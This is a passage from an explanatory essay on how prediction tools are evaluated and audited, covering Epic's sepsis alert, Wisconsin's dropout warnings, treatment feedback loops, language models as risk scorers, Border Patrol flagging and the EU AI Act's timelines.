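The last row affects how to interpret the others. During patients' first hour at the hospital, the model gives no reliable score to those without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis by the end of that hour. This left 70% of cases at Michigan, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of the total.

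The alerts may also have affected the outcome they were tested against. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can therefore turn the patient into a recorded case, which makes the alert look correct. Cases that everyone misses are never recorded. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy, but note that the sepsis rate did not change significantly after the switch. That is reassuring about the switch, but every site was already using alerts from the old version, so comparing the rates before and after cannot show how many cases the alerts added.

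The researchers could not test both models silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts. Silent testing would have been easier before any hospital relied on them. The 2026 study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives, which would take a trial. Such a trial is feasible, since Yasir Tarabichi, a co-author, led a randomised test of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department, published in 2022.

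### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched a prediction system that ranked pupils well but may not have helped them. It estimated the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and race. Schools saw a label of low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended starting with the high-risk pupils, but schools chose what help to give, if any.

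In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of pupils labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the department's early estimate of 0.86 but higher than that of most pretrial tools.

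The scores underestimated the chance of graduating for both groups, especially white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school working up from the lowest scores would therefore reach white pupils before others at equal risk. Non-white pupils had lower priority because their scores were more accurate, but an auditor who compared only accuracy by race would have concluded that the difference benefited them.

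To estimate whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label, a score of roughly 0.755. Chicago had ruled out this kind of comparison by editing its list by hand.

Among 1,888 pupils near the cutoff for the high-risk label, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation, but the data are also consistent with no gain. The method can't estimate the effect on pupils far below the cutoff, who might have benefited more or less. Two earlier randomised trials of such systems, with 73 and 41 schools, found slightly less chronic absence and no other clear improvement.

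Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. When the researchers predicted graduation using only facts about schools and districts, they could pick out a group of pupils at least as suitable for help as the group chosen by individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be a more practical way to raise graduation rates, since the state could direct money and training to whole schools.

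The Wisconsin researchers assume that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If it works best for those in the most trouble, individual scores become more useful. Targeting by district could also easily miss a struggling pupil in a wealthy district. The researchers warn against applying the result to places without Wisconsin's highly segregated districts. Still, any agency can copy their test by checking whether a personal score beats the simplest rule that could direct the same help.

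### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can also harm people while its accuracy holds or even improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer terminal cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people radiotherapy would have helped.

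The figures below are invented to show the effect. They assume 100 patients of each kind and no benefit from radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours.

| Policy | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 25 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

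In this example, a calibration check would detect a problem, since the model predicted that 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 25% did. But the usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model. The refitted model would correctly predict 25% survival, and the hospital would continue to withhold treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. If acting on the predictions had changed any group's outcomes, the old predictions for that group would no longer match its outcomes. So if calibration stays perfect after launch, either doctors treated everyone as before or the changes in treatment made no difference.

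Conversely, the AUC can fall when a model leads to effective treatment, just as preventing shootings makes a list of likely victims look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the poor 2021 result for Epic's sepsis alert. It is probably not the main explanation, because the old version still did worse than the new one in 2026, when it ran silently and no doctor was acting on its scores.

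*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger in a hypothetical model that decides who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model rules out patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, their survival may worsen because they no longer get ECMO. Later improvements in the technology might have saved some of them, but the hospital would have no data showing this.

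Both papers rely on constructed examples and do not show how often this happens. The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact. The warning still matters in practice, because American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring AI focuses on predictive performance. Regulators would also need to track who gets treated and what happens to them.

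### Whether validation is enough

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, which also covers the PSA and Epic's alert, Wang and colleagues doubt that better testing can fix this kind of decision-making. They argue that predictions about individuals fail for recurring reasons. For example, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, the people being scored may differ from those in the training data, and there are limits on how well anyone can predict a person's future. Even accurate predictions may lead to bad decisions. The team found these problems in all eight systems they studied closely, and they want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system does no harm.

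Defenders of risk scores argue that officials will judge people's futures anyway, so the scores should be compared with unaided human judgement. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin made this case for pretrial tools, and it has a long history. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites 1928 work on predicting parole outcomes and a review of 56 years of research comparing clinicians with statistical formulas.

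The disagreement is partly about what to compare the tool with. Formulas tend to predict better than untrained people reading a full file, as Lin and colleagues found, but judges in the two PSA trials did not clearly make better decisions overall with the score than without it.

Wang and colleagues' objections are strongest where an agency could do without individual predictions. Wisconsin could help whole schools, and a court could send every defendant a reminder. A defender who compares the tool only with human guesses leaves out these options.

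A trial with three groups of officials would test the claims of both the critics and the defenders of risk scores. The first group would decide without the score, the second would see it, and the third would spend the same amount of money on a rule that needs no personal prediction, such as help for everyone in certain schools. If the second group's clients did best on an outcome the officials did not record themselves, that would weaken the critics' case. The defenders' case would be weaker if the third group's clients did as well as the second's.

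### Language models as risk scorers

An official can now give a case file to a general-purpose language model and ask how likely the person is to reoffend. Current models may do better than the 2024 model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested on the Dane County cases, but any language model is harder to audit than a points table.

The prompt is part of the formula, which makes testing harder. A rewording of the prompt or an update by the company that runs the model can change the answer, so an agency would have to keep the prompt and the model version constant and retest after any change. The same file may also get different answers on different runs, so an auditor would need to run each case several times and report the spread.

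Old records are also a poor test of a language model, which may have been trained on them. ProPublica's Broward data, including outcomes, have been online since 2016, so good results on them could come from memory. Press reports create the same problem for any well-known case. The safest method is to record the model's predictions for current cases, withhold them from the officials deciding those cases, and wait for the outcomes.

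### Drivers flagged by the US Border Patrol

In the United States, federal agents use predictions to choose drivers for police to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) recounts a 2025 Associated Press report that Border Patrol software scans licence-plate camera records and marks vehicles as suspicious because of their routes. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol also has "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which study people's financial activity and pass names to local police.

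Police in Montana stopped a driver, officially for an obstructed licence plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. The case became public because he obtained a government document while defending himself in court. The document showed that a targeting team had flagged him for financial patterns it associated with drug crime.

The criteria for flagging people are not public, as Cushing and Masnick point out in *Predictive policing*, so outsiders cannot recalculate a flag. An audit is harder still when police record a pretext for the stop, such as a licence-plate matter. Outsiders then cannot count how many flagged drivers police stopped or what they found, and the agency may be unable to either. An auditor would also need to know whether the agency counts a charge like the one in Montana as a successful prediction about drugs.

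Border Patrol could publish the number of people it flagged, the number stopped and the share found with evidence of the suspected crime, without revealing its criteria. That share would be the system's positive predictive value among stopped drivers. The figures would not show how many offenders the system missed, because police rarely search drivers whom nobody suspects.

Immigration officers use a tool called ELITE, which gives a confidence score for a person's address. Laperruque describes an officer who testified in a case about a raid that he did not know what data the tool's recommendations were based on. The score would be fairly easy to check. The agency could compare the scores with how often officers found the person at the address. It could also check a random sample of low-scoring addresses, without raiding them, to see how often the person did live there.

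### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which lists the ban as in force since February 2025, describes it more broadly as individual prediction of criminal offences. A tool that supports a human assessment is classed as high-risk instead. Bijlsma and colleagues note that OxRec would be prohibited if no human were involved.

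The human assessment therefore carries a lot of legal weight, although officers using OxRec and VioGén usually ended up agreeing with the software. To tell whether the officers had merely approved the software's result, a regulator would need to know what they thought before they saw it.

The European Union's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, postponed the duties for uses such as policing, education and credit to December 2, 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, one reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that developers need. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Systems that public authorities already use have longer, so the date for OxRec is August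 2030.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but a tool could meet those requirements without anyone showing that it improves decisions. It is also unclear which tools the Act covers. Bijlsma and colleagues are not convinced by the Dutch inspectorate's reason for excluding the three tools for sexual offences, and expect the EU's Court of Justice to settle how much statistical software the Act covers. Some of these instruments can also be filled in on paper. The Act would not apply to an officer who did that, even with the same questions, weights and score, because the officer would not be using a machine-based system.
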